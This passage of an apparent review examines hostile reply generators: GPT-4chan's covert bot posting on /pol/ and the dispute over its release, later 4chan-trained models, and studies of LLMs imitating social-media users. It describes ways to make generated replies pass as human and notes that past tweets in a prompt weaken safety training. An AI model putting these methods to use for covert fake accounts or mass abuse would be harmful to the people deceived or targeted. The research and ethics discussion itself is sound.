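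The value of a survey depends on whether messages that do well in it also do well in the field. Tappin and Hewitt found only a handful of studies that had tested the same messages in both settings. Their best guess at the correlation was 0.5, with 0.2 as a pessimistic value and 0.8 as an optimistic one. Sanders and colleagues gave no such estimate for generated replies, which require two relationships to hold. When a message's wording changes, the sentiment of the generated replies would have to change as that of real replies does. The sentiment of real replies, which come from the few people who answer a health agency, would also have to predict what everyone else does.

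## GPT-4chan, a hostile model posted to a forum and released to the public

Sanders and colleagues relied on their readers not to misuse a reply generator. The same year, the Swiss machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher built a far more hostile model called GPT-4chan. He let it post on a message board without telling the board's users, and put it online for anyone to download. He revealed the project on June 3, 2022, in a YouTube video in which he called it the worst AI ever.

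In the dispute that followed, people often did not distinguish between training a model on hateful text, posting its output covertly, and releasing the model to the public. An organisation that wants an accurate preview of hostile replies only has to do the first.

### Ten bots on /pol/

Kilcher started from GPT-J, an open base model with six billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. He fine-tuned it on *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, a public research dataset of about 134.5 million posts in 3.3 million threads. The posts came from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where racist, antisemitic and misogynistic messages are routine. The project took about three months, according to Andrey Kurenkov's account in the online magazine The Gradient (2022).

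Kilcher then connected the model to a bot that posted on /pol/ by itself. He had routed its traffic through the Seychelles, and users soon noticed how often someone from that small country was posting. According to The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan's pile o' bile* (2022), they named the poster "seychelles anon". Some suspected a government agent or a whole team, while others suspected a bot but were told that no bot would answer like that.

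Kilcher added nine more bots. Mellor (2022) reports in *'This breaches every principle of human research ethics'* that the ten bots wrote 30,000 posts in two 24-hour periods. The nine new ones produced about 15,000 in one day, more than one post per bot per minute. By Kilcher's count, that was over a tenth of the board's posts that day.

The bots sometimes submitted blank messages, which revealed that they were bots. People on 4chan often post a picture with no text. The model had learned only from the text of posts, so it imitated these by writing nothing, and the bots couldn't post pictures.

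Kilcher said the model "perfectly encapsulated" the board's offensiveness, nihilism, trolling and distrust. But passing for a person shows only that individual posts were plausible, not that the bots were abusive as often as real users or towards the same targets. Kilcher also told Vice, for *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'* (2022), that his bots were "by far the mildest, most timid content" on 4chan. If that's right, the model understated the board's hostility and imitated it less faithfully than he claimed. He kept logs of the bots' exchanges and offered them to researchers. Running a toxicity classifier over the bots' posts and the human posts around them would have been a good test, but Kilcher had dropped his early plan to write a paper on the experiment.

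The estimates of toxicity that did circulate were rough. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Kathryn Cramer (KCramer), then a graduate student at the University of Vermont, described giving the model four harmless tweets. Three of the four results were offensive. One contained only a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Cramer guessed from this that perhaps 20,000 of the bots' 30,000 posts were toxic. Three out of four is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 99%, and the bots had been answering 4chan threads, not tweets. Her test is better evidence that GPT-4chan, like the base models that Gehman and colleagues studied, needed no special prompting to produce abuse.

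### The case for training it

Some of Kilcher's most prominent critics accepted that building such a model could be legitimate. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical doctor and AI safety researcher, wrote in KCramer's thread that there was "nothing wrong with making a 4chan-based model and testing how it behaves". Cramer partly sympathized with Kilcher's impatience with polite models. She told Vice that the restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-3 were "deeply annoying" and that she thought they distorted its results. Sanders and colleagues gave a similar reason for leaving toxicity in.

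Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thought the model could help researchers study the toxic parts of the web that developers sometimes include in large models' pretraining data. But Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Vice that nothing good could come of the project.

Kilcher had suggested one specific use, which was detecting toxic text. Boing Boing's *AI text generator trained on 4chan* (2022) reproduces what appears to be the relevant passage from the model card, the documentation that a developer publishes with a model. The method compares how probable a text is under GPT-4chan with how probable it is under the original GPT-J:

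score = log P(text under GPT-4chan) − log P(text under GPT-J).

Suppose a comment has ten tokens, and each is 1.3 times as probable under GPT-4chan as under GPT-J. The whole comment is then 1.3¹⁰ ≈ 14 times as probable, and the score is about 2.6. Subtracting GPT-J's log-probability matters because a short comment made of common words is fairly probable under any model, whether or not the comment is hostile. A positive score means that fine-tuning on /pol/ made the text more likely.

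Kilcher described the first results as promising, but the score measures how much a text resembles /pol/. It could be high for a harmless joke in the board's slang and low for a cruel remark in formal English. Detection also doesn't require public access to a generator, since a research group could keep the model private and run a service that returns only the scores.

### Posting to people who had not agreed

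Oakden-Rayner objected to the bots on grounds of medical ethics. Kilcher had experimented on people without their knowledge or consent, on a forum that Oakden-Rayner said many teenagers used and where the risk of radicalisation was well known. No ethics board would have approved the experiment. Medicine has such boards because researchers have a long history of harming people, often from disempowered groups, by experimenting on them without consent. On this view, the posting was wrong even if nobody could later identify a reader who was harmed.

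Kilcher replied that he was a YouTuber playing a prank, not an academic. He said that people who visit /pol/ expect both bots and foul language, and that he had limited how long the bots ran and how much they posted. The strength of this defence is its focus on what the bots added, since someone reading /pol/ that day would have seen plenty of similar posts from humans.

Other researchers answered that even small additions of toxic content matter. Anna Rogers, who works on language models, compared the effect on readers' mental health to passive smoking, whose harm accumulates. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, argued that the bots had reinforced the views of people on the board and might have pushed someone over the edge. Neither could point to a case of such harm. The one lasting change Mellor reports is that users kept accusing each other of being bots after Kilcher had withdrawn his.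 This is much less serious than radicalisation, but it is hard to reconcile with Kilcher's claim that the only effect was some puzzlement about the Seychelles.

The consent objection doesn't apply to the health tool in its intended use. A social media manager who asks for 30 replies to a draft knows that a program wrote them, and nobody else has to read them. The objection would apply if someone posted those replies from fake accounts.

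On June 21, the Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich published a statement calling Kilcher's actions "a clear example of irresponsible practice" that deserved censure (Liang and Reich, 2022). By July 5, 360 people had signed it, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and two of the researchers who had built the 4chan dataset. Liang and Reich accept that there could be a reasonable case for training a model on toxic speech, for instance to detect it, but they object that Kilcher deployed the bots deceptively. They make no argument about whether he should have let people download the model, although Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, describes the statement as a censure of the release.

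Dustin Tran, a scientist at Google Brain, opposed the model's unrestricted deployment but objected to the letter. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes him as saying that condemning "a single independent researcher" smelled of "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" and that there must be more civil and practical approaches. Vee asks who else shared responsibility, since Kilcher had relied on an open model, a dataset academics had published and a site that hosted the result.

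The letter had some merit, because Kilcher worked outside any institution, so no ethics board had authority over him and public criticism was one of the few sanctions available. But Tran was right that it offered little practical help. It included no procedure for the next person with a hostile model to follow, and the signatories did not ask for limits on the dataset, which anyone could still download. Kilcher had already told The Verge that, if he had to criticise himself, it would mostly be for starting the project, because he could have spent the time on something with a better outcome for the community.

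### The demand for a concrete harm

In his best-known argument, Kilcher asked Oakden-Rayner for an "actual, concrete instance of harm" from the model's release, one that GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple database of swear words could not also have caused.

This is a reasonable way to measure what a release adds, and some of the facts supported him. GPT-J and the 4chan posts were both already public, so someone with the right skills could have rebuilt the model. Feldman and colleagues had already shown how few tweets it takes to change a model's tone. Kilcher also withheld the code for his bots, which he called the hard part of the engineering. He pointed out that most websites require a login, that even 4chan had blocked him, and that GPT-4chan was unsuitable for a targeted campaign because it was hard to make it generate anything specific.

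Keyes told Vice that asking for an actual case of harm missed the point because the harm was foreseeable. Keyes compared the release to throwing gas station cards over a prison wall, which is stupid even before any parolee starts a fire. In The Gradient, Kurenkov compared it to publishing a malware toolkit and declaring it safe a few days later because nobody had yet reported damage. He added that GPT-4chan, unlike GPT-J, spared a would-be abuser the work of collecting data and training, and Kilcher had also published code for running it on a server. Kilcher conceded that the effect of releasing more information is "never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant here.

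The lack of a documented case was weak evidence in either direction, because the argument took place within days of the release and an anonymous insult doesn't show which model wrote it. Kilcher also kept the bot code private, which weakens his position because it implies that withholding one component makes misuse harder. The same reasoning applies to the trained model, though perhaps less strongly.

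A ready-made hostile model saves an abuser less work than it did in 2022, because rebuilding one has become easier. Münker and colleagues used short fine-tuning runs on a model somewhat larger than GPT-4chan, which was a much smaller job than training on the whole of /pol/. A run like that would be enough for many people who wanted a hostile reply generator. Restricting access to a ready-made model therefore prevents less than it did, and Kilcher's argument is stronger now than when he made it.

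His point about targeting shows that the most offensive model is not necessarily the most useful for harassment. GPT-4chan's average output was surely more offensive than that of the tool from Sanders and colleagues, but GPT-4chan would have been harder to aim at a particular official because it continued anonymous threads.

After criticising the project, Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned. The messages resulted from the public quarrel, and nobody has suggested that GPT-4chan wrote them.

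### From a warning to a full block

Kilcher contacted Hugging Face before uploading the model. The company was working on gated access, which limits a model to people who identify themselves and accept conditions, but the feature wasn't ready. Kilcher published the model with open access, and Hugging Face added restrictions over the following days. Lewis Tunstall, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote afterwards that the company should probably have asked Kilcher to wait.

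The first safeguard was a warning in the model card. Kilcher wrote that offensive output was very likely, and strongly recommended against deploying the model without understanding its behaviour and strictly limiting the scope and duration of its use. This was useful to a careful researcher, but someone looking for a source of abuse could see it as a reason to use the model.

Hugging Face then disabled the demo on the model's page. Delangue explained that, after much internal debate, the company would keep the model up as long as the card and video warned clearly about its problems and the demo stayed off. He gave several research reasons for keeping it up, including what it had shown about existing benchmarks. Turning off the demo stopped casual visitors from generating slurs on the site, but it didn't affect anyone who downloaded the model. One participant in KCramer's thread argued that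 Hugging Face had restricted the less dangerous option, because a single reply in a demo is much less dangerous than the enormous number that a downloaded model can produce automatically. Kilcher had also set up a demo on his own website, which he mentioned when he announced the release on Reddit (ykilcher, *This is the worst AI ever*).

Oakden-Rayner proposed a stricter process, modelled on how medical researchers share sensitive data. Applicants would register, describe their planned research and sign a data-use agreement. Researchers who want access to MIMIC, a collection of hospital records, must also pass a course on research ethics. Oakden-Rayner's process wouldn't physically prevent misuse, but the host would know who had the model and what they had promised to do with it. An open download creates no such record. Kurenkov asserted that most of the downloads clearly weren't by academics,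 but nobody had asked the downloaders who they were.

On June 7, Hugging Face rushed out a first version of its gate and applied it to GPT-4chan. A user who wanted the model "for research purposes" clicked through but still couldn't load the model. Another user replied with links to copies on GitHub and the Internet Archive, so by then the gate did little to restrict access.

Hugging Face soon blocked all downloads. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4chan the worst AI ever*, the company later made the block indefinite because it found no licence or access control that would ensure people used the model only for research. That is a very high standard, and medical data agreements don't meet it either. They instead make a known person answerable for breaking the rules.

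By the time the model was removed, people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times. Copies remained available elsewhere, and text-generation-webui's *GPT-4chan*, a documentation page for a program that runs models on a home computer, directed users to torrents and direct downloads. The main problem was that the safeguards came after the upload. A registration system might have kept the number of copies small if it had been in place earlier, but restricting the original page could not recall copies people already had.

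Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, found that Hugging Face's terms allowed it to remove anything that caused it concern, but that it had no content policy for a case like this. The company published one in August 2022 and rewrote it in June 2023. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* includes gating and disabling access among its standard options for high-risk models.

### ToxiGen released text instead of a generator

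Kurenkov compared GPT-4chan with several research projects that had also used language models to generate hate speech. One was *ToxiGen*, a large machine-generated dataset for training classifiers to recognise hate speech, including the implicit kind. *ToxiGen* acknowledged that its methods could produce harmful language, but argued that the benefit to content moderation was far greater. People who wanted the dataset had to state their intentions on a form. According to The Gradient, none of these projects released a model trained to generate hate speech.

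A dataset gives a classifier a fixed set of offensive examples to learn from, whereas a generator can produce new abuse indefinitely and fit it to any message. *ToxiGen* therefore helped train classifiers, a purpose that both critics and defenders of GPT-4chan thought legitimate, with less risk than a generator. Kurenkov acknowledged that a determined person could still lie on the form or follow the published method.

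A fixed dataset can't be used to preview public reactions, because an agency needs replies to a message that nobody has seen yet. The developers of a preview tool could still keep the model on their own server and give users only the replies.

### A truthfulness score no better than guessing

Kilcher claimed that training on 4chan "measurably leads to a more truthful model". His evidence was that GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions.

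On the multiple-choice version, however, GPT-4chan chose the right answer 22.5% of the time, about the same as random guessing (22.6%). The older models did worse than guessing because they had learned the misconceptions from human text and chose them over the true answers. Fine-tuning that made such a model's answers random would raise its score to 22.6% without teaching it any facts. Kurenkov therefore argued in The Gradient that GPT-4chan had probably forgotten some misconceptions, and that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings would have raised its score even more.

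GPT-4chan also did better when it wrote its own answers. The benchmark counts an answer as truthful if it states nothing false, so a refusal or an irrelevant remark can pass. This favors a model that ignores the question and complains about something else. The automatic grader was a version of GPT-3 that had probably been trained to grade few answers in the style of /pol/.

Kilcher later said that he had meant to expose the benchmark's weakness, and Vee considers this a legitimate contribution to research. The result supports his criticism of the benchmark, but it gives no reason to think that hostile training data makes a model more honest. Other researchers could have checked the result through gated access.

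### Later models trained on 4chan

People built successors to GPT-4chan despite the block on it. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, v2ray announced an 8-billion-parameter model based on Meta's Llama 3.1 and a 24-billion-parameter model based on Mistral Small. The training posts came mostly from 2023 and from boards other than /pol/, so the models may be less extreme than the original. v2ray said that 4chan was a good source of coherent replies and that talking to an imitation of it was fun.

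v2ray posted links to the full models and to compressed versions, and told people to use them only for research and to moderate the responses before posting them online, which suggests that v2ray expected some people to post them. Featherless' *GPT4chan-24B* (2025) dates the larger model to February 4, 2025 and lists it under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, so the research-only condition looks more like a request than a rule.

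A closer successor has much stricter terms. frzr-labs' *Yotsuba* is Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, further trained on more than 2 million /pol/ threads from the same dataset Kilcher used. Applicants must share their contact details, and frzr-labs grants access case by case to researchers, institutions and safety teams whose legitimacy it can verify. The licence forbids showing the output to anyone who hasn't consented to see it, including by posting it in public. These terms address both of Oakden-Rayner's objections, to covert posting and to free access. But although frzr-labs restricts the download, it also links to a website where people can try the model. Hugging Face at first did the opposite with GPT-4chan in 2022, closing the demo and leaving the download open. The newer arrangement is safer against mass posting if the website limits how much each visitor can generate.

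Yotsuba's TruthfulQA score also moved in the opposite direction from GPT-4chan's. On a version of the test that measures how much probability a model gives to the true answers, Qwen scored 56.33 and Yotsuba scored 48.54. frzr-labs attributes the drop to conspiracy theories and satire in the training data. They may have contributed, but Yotsuba's score on one set of mathematics problems fell by even more, from 36.30 to 27.78, and conspiracy theories are an unlikely cause of that. A simpler explanation that fits both models is that training on 4chan partly overwrites what a model had learned before. This raises the TruthfulQA score if the model had mostly learned popular misconceptions and lowers it if the model had learned the right answers.

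## Models asked to reply as particular social media users

Nobody measured whether GPT-4chan was as abusive as the people it imitated. Researchers can compare a model with a real user by picking a post the user answered, asking the model to answer it as that person, and comparing the two replies. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 did this with hundreds or thousands of users, and two of them measured toxicity. These studies and some related experiments show that a model's replies can be milder or more hostile than those of the person it imitates. The difference depends a lot on how the developer trained the model and how much of the person's writing it receives.

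### A political label or thirty past tweets

In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) studied conversations on X about the 2024 US presidential election. They selected 1,186 users who had each written at least 50 earlier tweets, and took about 3,900 of their replies. Six models, a small and a large one from each of Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, then answered the tweets those users had replied to.

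The team gave each model two kinds of prompt. One contained only the user's political leaning, as a number from −1 (Democratic) to 1 (Republican). The team calculated this number by having a classifier label 50 of the user's tweets as pro-Democratic, neutral or pro-Republican, and averaging the results. The other prompt contained the user's name, biography and 30 past tweets instead. In both, the team asked for a reply of at most 100 characters that fitted the user's profile.

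The team scored all the replies with Perspective and counted those above 0.6 as toxic. About 5% of the real replies were toxic. The models rarely wrote anything toxic when given only a political leaning. They did so more often when the prompt included the past tweets, and Google's two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the smaller Gemma 3, then exceeded the human rate.

Nudo and colleagues suggest that the past tweets weaken the models' safety training. A model trained not to insult people in political replies can still produce an insult after 30 tweets that contain several, because an insult is a likely continuation. If so, a reply generator can produce hostile replies without fine-tuning, which makes misuse easier, since pasting tweets into a prompt takes no technical skill.

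### Comparing a reply with the user's own tweets

A rate of 5% is an average over polite people and habitually rude ones. To find out whether a model was too toxic for the particular person it was imitating, the team ranked each generated reply against the 30 tweets in its prompt:

P(t) = (1/M) × Σⱼ 1(rⱼ ≤ t)

Here t is the toxicity score of the generated reply, r₁ to r₃₀ are the scores of the user's past tweets, and M is 30. The expression 1(rⱼ ≤ t) equals 1 if tweet j is no more toxic than the reply, and 0 otherwise. A reply more toxic than 27 of the 30 tweets, and less toxic than the other three, therefore ranks at 27/30 = 0.9.

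If a model's replies had the same mix of toxicity as the user's tweets, every rank would be equally likely, apart from ties. The average rank would be 0.5, and only about 3% of replies (1 in 31) would outrank all 30 tweets. Most models' ranks centred above 0.5, and those of the large Mistral and DeepSeek models leaned towards the high end. The ranks of Google's models were spread fairly evenly, except for a sharp peak at 1.0, where a reply is at least as toxic as every sampled tweet from that user.

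A high rank doesn't necessarily mean a reply is abusive. If all of someone's past tweets score below 0.05, a slightly irritable reply scoring 0.15 ranks at 1.0 but is still well below the 0.6 threshold. The ranking also lacks a control, because Nudo and colleagues plotted the ranks of generated replies only. People may be ruder when they answer strangers than when they post for their followers, so their real replies might also rank above 0.5. It is therefore unclear how much of the overshoot was the models' error.

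### Generative exaggeration

The team calls the broader pattern generative exaggeration, a model's tendency to overstate the most noticeable traits of the person it imitates. It was easiest to see in emojis and hashtags. About 13% of real pro-Democratic replies contained an emoji and 4% a hashtag. In the pro-Democratic replies that the large Mistral model wrote from past tweets, the emoji and hashtag figures were both about 51%. The large DeepSeek model used the rainbow emoji almost 20 times as often as real users did.

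Political opinions also became more uniform. The team measured how consistently replies matched a user's politics by giving the user a leaning C and each reply a label s, both −1, 0 or 1. The loss for a reply is |C − s|/2, and consistency is 1 minus the average loss. If half of a Republican's replies are pro-Republican and half are neutral, the losses are 0 and 0.5, so the average is 0.25 and the consistency is 0.75. A model that imitates this user but writes only pro-Republican replies scores 1, so it is more consistent than the user but a less accurate imitation.

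DeepSeek showed a similar pattern. When it imitated Republicans, the share of its replies that matched their politics rose from about 45% with the label alone to 95% with past tweets. But when it imitated neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. Counts in the paper's supplement suggest that 48% of all the real replies took no side, compared with under 8% of DeepSeek's. Many people who reply to political tweets are joking, asking something or complaining about the person who posted, but DeepSeek's imitations of them mostly took a side.

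One printed example shows a different kind of error, in which Gemma's reply matched the user's politics but didn't fit the tweet being answered. The tweet scolded people who were refusing to vote for Joe Biden. The real user answered that people would lose their rights by voting for Biden. Gemma's reply opened with "Exactly!", as if agreeing with the tweet, and then called Biden a menace.

Nudo and colleagues report that the models exaggerated both left-leaning and right-leaning users, but caricatured right-leaning ones more. The hashtag results support this only weakly, since the excess was just slightly greater in Republican replies. In the supplementary counts, when the prompt included past tweets, every model wrote at least twice as many pro-Democratic replies as the real users had, and fewer pro-Republican ones. An organisation that treated the output as a sample of public opinion could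 therefore have underestimated the number of Republicans and thought them cruder than they were.

Nudo and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to training, arguing that models reduce their prediction error by giving extra weight to slogans and other partisan words. That is doubtful for basic training, because the loss is lowest when slogans are as frequent in the output as in the data. The prompt is a more likely cause. They told the model that the biography reflected "your ideology, and your values" and asked for a tweet to match, and an actor given those directions would probably exaggerate too. They think prompt design was not responsible, but their results changed a great deal between two prompts, and they tested no fine-tuned models. They showed that models exaggerate when told to play a part, but a reply generator fine-tuned on real replies, like the 2022 public health tool, gets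 no such directions and may not exaggerate.

### A Turing test with a classifier as the judge

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a person exchanges messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Because short posts easily fool people, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) used software as the judge in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*.

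The researchers took 20 real replies from each of 250 users on X, 492 users of Reddit's r/politics, and 59 groups of similar accounts on Bluesky. Nine open models, all but one with 4 to 8 billion parameters, wrote one-sentence replies to the same posts. At first, the prompt included a description of the user that GPT-4o had written from the user's earlier replies.

The team then trained BERT, a small language model often used for classification, to tell human replies from generated ones, using equal numbers of each. On replies it had not seen, BERT was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

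This is a hard test to pass. BERT was trained on many replies from the model it was tested on, and it could use any regularity, including ones like average word length that have no bearing on public opinion. A preview tool could fail the test and still be useful. The test matters more to someone who wants to post generated replies from fake accounts without being caught.

Pagan and colleagues tried several ways to make the replies more human. Describing the user made almost no difference. Adding ten of the user's past replies cut BERT's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding the user's earlier posts on related subjects cut it by another 2 to 10. They also had each model write 20 candidate replies and used a second classifier to pick the one most likely to pass as human, which typically lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points. BERT was still right 70–80% of the time.

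Base models were harder to detect than instruction-tuned ones, but the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was no harder to detect than the 8-billion one. Pagan's team suggests that instruction tuning leaves regularities of style that make the text look more machine-made. Earlier comparisons of toxicity found that it also makes models politer. *Too Good to be Bad (2025)*, a study of models playing fictional villains, reports that safety training made characters who depend on traits like deceit or cruelty less convincing.

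Fine-tuning made most of the instruction-tuned models harder to detect, but it often made the base models easier to detect. That may be why it helped Münker and colleagues, whose Qwen3 model was instruction-tuned and had more politeness for fine-tuning to remove.

### Toxicity remained a giveaway

To find out how the generated replies differed from human ones, the team trained another classifier, a random forest, on features that people can interpret. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which sorts replies using tests such as whether a reply has more than two hashtags or whether its toxicity score is above 0.1. The more a feature helps to separate human from generated replies, the higher its importance. Toxicity was among the most important features for nearly all the models.

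The better prompts fixed some other differences. On X, hashtags and emojis had been strong clues but became much less important. Toxicity, however, rose into the top three features on X and Reddit, and became less prominent only on Bluesky.

This rise shows that the new prompts corrected toxicity less well than they corrected formatting. It doesn't show that the gap in toxicity grew, because importance is relative. If the models learn to use hashtags as people do, the remaining features account for more of what the classifier can still detect.

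A likely reason is that ten past replies contain little information about how often someone is abusive. If 5% of a user's replies are toxic, the chance that a sample of ten includes none is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 30 past tweets, as in the study by Nudo's team, the chance falls to about 21%. Abuse is also concentrated among some users, so a small sample will be misleading about many individuals. Ten replies are enough, however, to show whether a user likes emojis and how long their replies usually are.

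### Too mild or too hostile

Feature importance doesn't show which group scored higher. If people averaged a toxicity score of 0.10 and a model averaged 0.02, toxicity would help the random forest tell them apart, but it would also help if the scores were swapped. The paper's text doesn't state whether people or models scored higher. Ars Technica's report on the study, *Being too nice online is a dead giveaway for AI bots*, states that the models' toxicity scores were consistently lower than those of real replies on all three platforms.

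Other research makes this plausible. In *Unmasking the Imposters*, Tuck and Verma (2024) fine-tuned models on tweets and had them rewrite real tweets while keeping the same emotion. They measured toxicity with Toxic-BERT, the classifier Pagan's team used. Most of the models with ordinary safety training wrote less toxic tweets than humans did. Some "uncensored" versions, which other developers had retrained to remove restrictions, came close to the human level.

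Exceptions included the ordinary version of Llama 3, which was more toxic than the other safety-trained models, and an uncensored version of Qwen2, which stayed fairly mild. Tuck and Verma had the models always choose the most likely next token. This may have lowered all the models' toxicity, but it can't explain why the uncensored versions were often closer to people, since they used the same setting.

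Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, likewise found that four models' replies to social media posts were less emotionally intense than people's. They did not measure toxicity, but a model that rarely expresses strong emotion will probably write few insults.

In *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 1.0 Pro, an old Google model, the comment histories of people on r/science, a strictly moderated forum. The model's imitations again seem to have been too mild, although the researchers concluded that they overstated anger and understated joy. They define each difference as the real comment's score minus the generated one's, and report t-statistics of 42.96 for anger and −29.79 for joy. By that definition, the real comments were angrier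 and the generated ones more joyful. The researchers read the same signs correctly for formality, so the error is probably in their description of the emotion results.

*Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data? (2026)*, which compared real and generated cyberbullying conversations, provides a clearer case of excess toxicity. All the models made bullies and their supporters more toxic than the victims, as in the real data. Grok, the chatbot built into X, matched the pattern across roles most closely but greatly overstated how toxic everyone was.

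The evidence suggests that, with exceptions, a safety-trained model tends to be too polite when it knows little about a user and becomes more hostile when given examples of the user's writing, sometimes more hostile than the user. Assuming in advance that models are always too nice won't correct either error.

### Sounding human and saying what people said

Pagan's team also checked whether the generated replies meant the same as the real ones. They turned both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated texts. The prompts that made replies harder to detect also lowered their median similarity to the real ones, from 0.18 to 0.16 on X and from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit.

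They then chose among the 20 candidate replies in two ways, picking either the one most likely to pass as human or the one closest in meaning to the real reply.

| Median similarity to the real reply | Description of the user only | Best prompt, candidate most likely to pass as human | Best prompt, candidate closest in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
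| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

Pagan and colleagues conclude that sounding human and matching what people say are competing goals, but their figures suggest that the goals are largely unrelated, so improving one wouldn't improve the other. The two methods chose the same candidate about 5–10% of the time. Chance alone would produce 5%, and if the goals conflicted, the overlap should have been lower than that.

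A preview tool also couldn't achieve the gains in the last column. To find the candidate closest to the real reply, the team needed the real reply itself, which doesn't exist while an agency is still drafting its message. The column shows that the models sometimes produced a fairly good match, but an agency couldn't tell which of the 20 candidates it was.

Work on making replies undetectable helps someone running fake accounts much more than it helps a health agency. The agency needs replies that cover what people will say, and can tolerate some that sound a little artificial. Someone running fake accounts needs replies that pass as human, and may not care whether any real person would have written them.

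### Predicting a user's next comment

Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, give models a task they call conditioned comment prediction. A model gets a post or news article and some information about a user, and has to predict the user's comment from them.

The team used posts and replies from X in English and German, and comments in Luxembourgish from the website of RTL, Luxembourg's main news broadcaster. For each language they chose 3,800 users for training and another 650 for testing. They kept up to 30 exchanges per user, held back each user's last reply, and asked three instruction-tuned models with about 8 billion parameters to predict it. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning.

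Two of their measures show what fine-tuning changed. BLEU rises with the number of word sequences that the generated and real comments share. Embedding distance measures how far apart they are in meaning, so lower is better. These are the results for Llama 3.1, which saw both the user's past exchanges and a biography that another model had written:

| Language | BLEU, prompted only | BLEU, fine-tuned | Distance, prompted only | Distance, fine-tuned |
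|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.053 | 0.083 | 0.420 | 0.397 |
| German | 0.065 | 0.095 | 0.509 | 0.504 |
| Luxembourgish | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.579 | 0.605 |

In English, fine-tuning brought the replies closer to the users' own in both wording and meaning. In German it improved the wording but hardly changed the meaning. In Luxembourgish, of which the models had presumably seen little, it moved the meaning further from the users' replies. It did teach the models how long a comment should be. Ministral, a small model from Mistral, wrote Luxembourgish comments three times too long before fine-tuning and about the right length afterwards. Fine-tuned replies in a small language can therefore look right at a glance even though their meaning is further from what the users said. Schwager and colleagues caution that the datasets differ in more than language, and that some groups of users may be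 harder to predict.

A comparison within the English data is more informative for a tool that previews the public's reaction. The team also fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 that received only the post, with no information about the user.

| What the English model knew about the user | Distance, prompted only | Distance, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| Biography | 0.513 | 0.407 |
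| Past exchanges | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Both | 0.420 | 0.397 |

Fine-tuning alone cut the distance by 0.197, and adding the user's past exchanges cut it by only another 0.019. Most of what the model could learn about a reply came from the post and from how people on X generally talk. This supports the simpler design that Sanders and colleagues used in 2022, which predicted a crowd's replies without using anyone's history. The biography, which resembles the descriptions that many simulations rely on, added almost nothing once the model had the past exchanges.

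### Where the abuse went missing

Schwager and colleagues did not measure toxicity, and one of their examples shows why their other measures can't replace it. A post complained that the sweet brand Skittles had gone "woke". The real user replied that they had never liked Skittles, now knew why, and found it pathetic. The prompted model exaggerated the hostility, writing an obscene reply that called someone a total loser, and its distance was 0.27. The fine-tuned model repeated the part about never having liked Skittles but left out the contempt. The measure barely penalised this omission, and the reply scored far better, with a distance of 0.08.

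Fine-tuning didn't always make replies kinder. In one example, someone joked about a meeting that could have been an email. The real user and the prompted model both sympathised, but the fine-tuned model replied that the person should be grateful to have a job. A few examples can't show how common either error was.

The Luxembourgish comments can't be used to measure how abusive people are, because RTL's moderators remove abusive comments and, according to the researchers, the data contain none. A newsroom could use a model trained on them to predict what its published comment page will look like, but not how much abuse its moderators will have to delete.

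### The warning about misuse

The paper's ethics section is much more specific than the four sentences in the 2022 study. Schwager and colleagues warn that their methods could help someone fill a site with varied comments that seem to come from many people and get past simple bot detection. They add that an impersonator wouldn't need to break into an account, because a fine-tuned model performs well with only five to ten public replies. They also warn of propaganda tailored to particular groups. They acknowledge that the people whose posts they used had not agreed to be imitated, and that others could attribute fabricated posts to those people.

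The results are stronger evidence for the first danger than for the impersonation of individuals. A fine-tuned model wrote reasonably well-matched replies with no user history, so an operator could create many plausible fake users without collecting anyone's posts. Adding a person's history brought the replies only slightly closer to what that person would have said. But an impersonator could succeed with a post the person would never write if readers believed it was real, and the study did not test whether they would.

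The section identifies the risks without proposing any safeguards, though it points out that even people with few resources could use the method.

### From imitating users to predicting a reaction

The three designs test different parts of what a preview tool would need:

| | Nudo and colleagues | Pagan and colleagues | Schwager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users tested | 1,186 on X | 250 on X, 492 on Reddit, 59 groups of accounts on Bluesky | 650 per language, on X and RTL's website |
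| Models | Six, prompted | Nine, prompted and fine-tuned | Three, prompted and fine-tuned |
| Information about the user | Political leaning, or biography and 30 tweets | Description, ten past replies, related posts | Up to 29 past exchanges, biography, both or neither |
| Main question | Do replies keep the user's politics and tone? | Can a classifier tell them from real replies? | How close are they to the real reply? |
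| Toxicity | Low with the leaning only; above the human 5% for Google's models with past tweets | A persistent difference, reportedly because models were too mild | Not measured |

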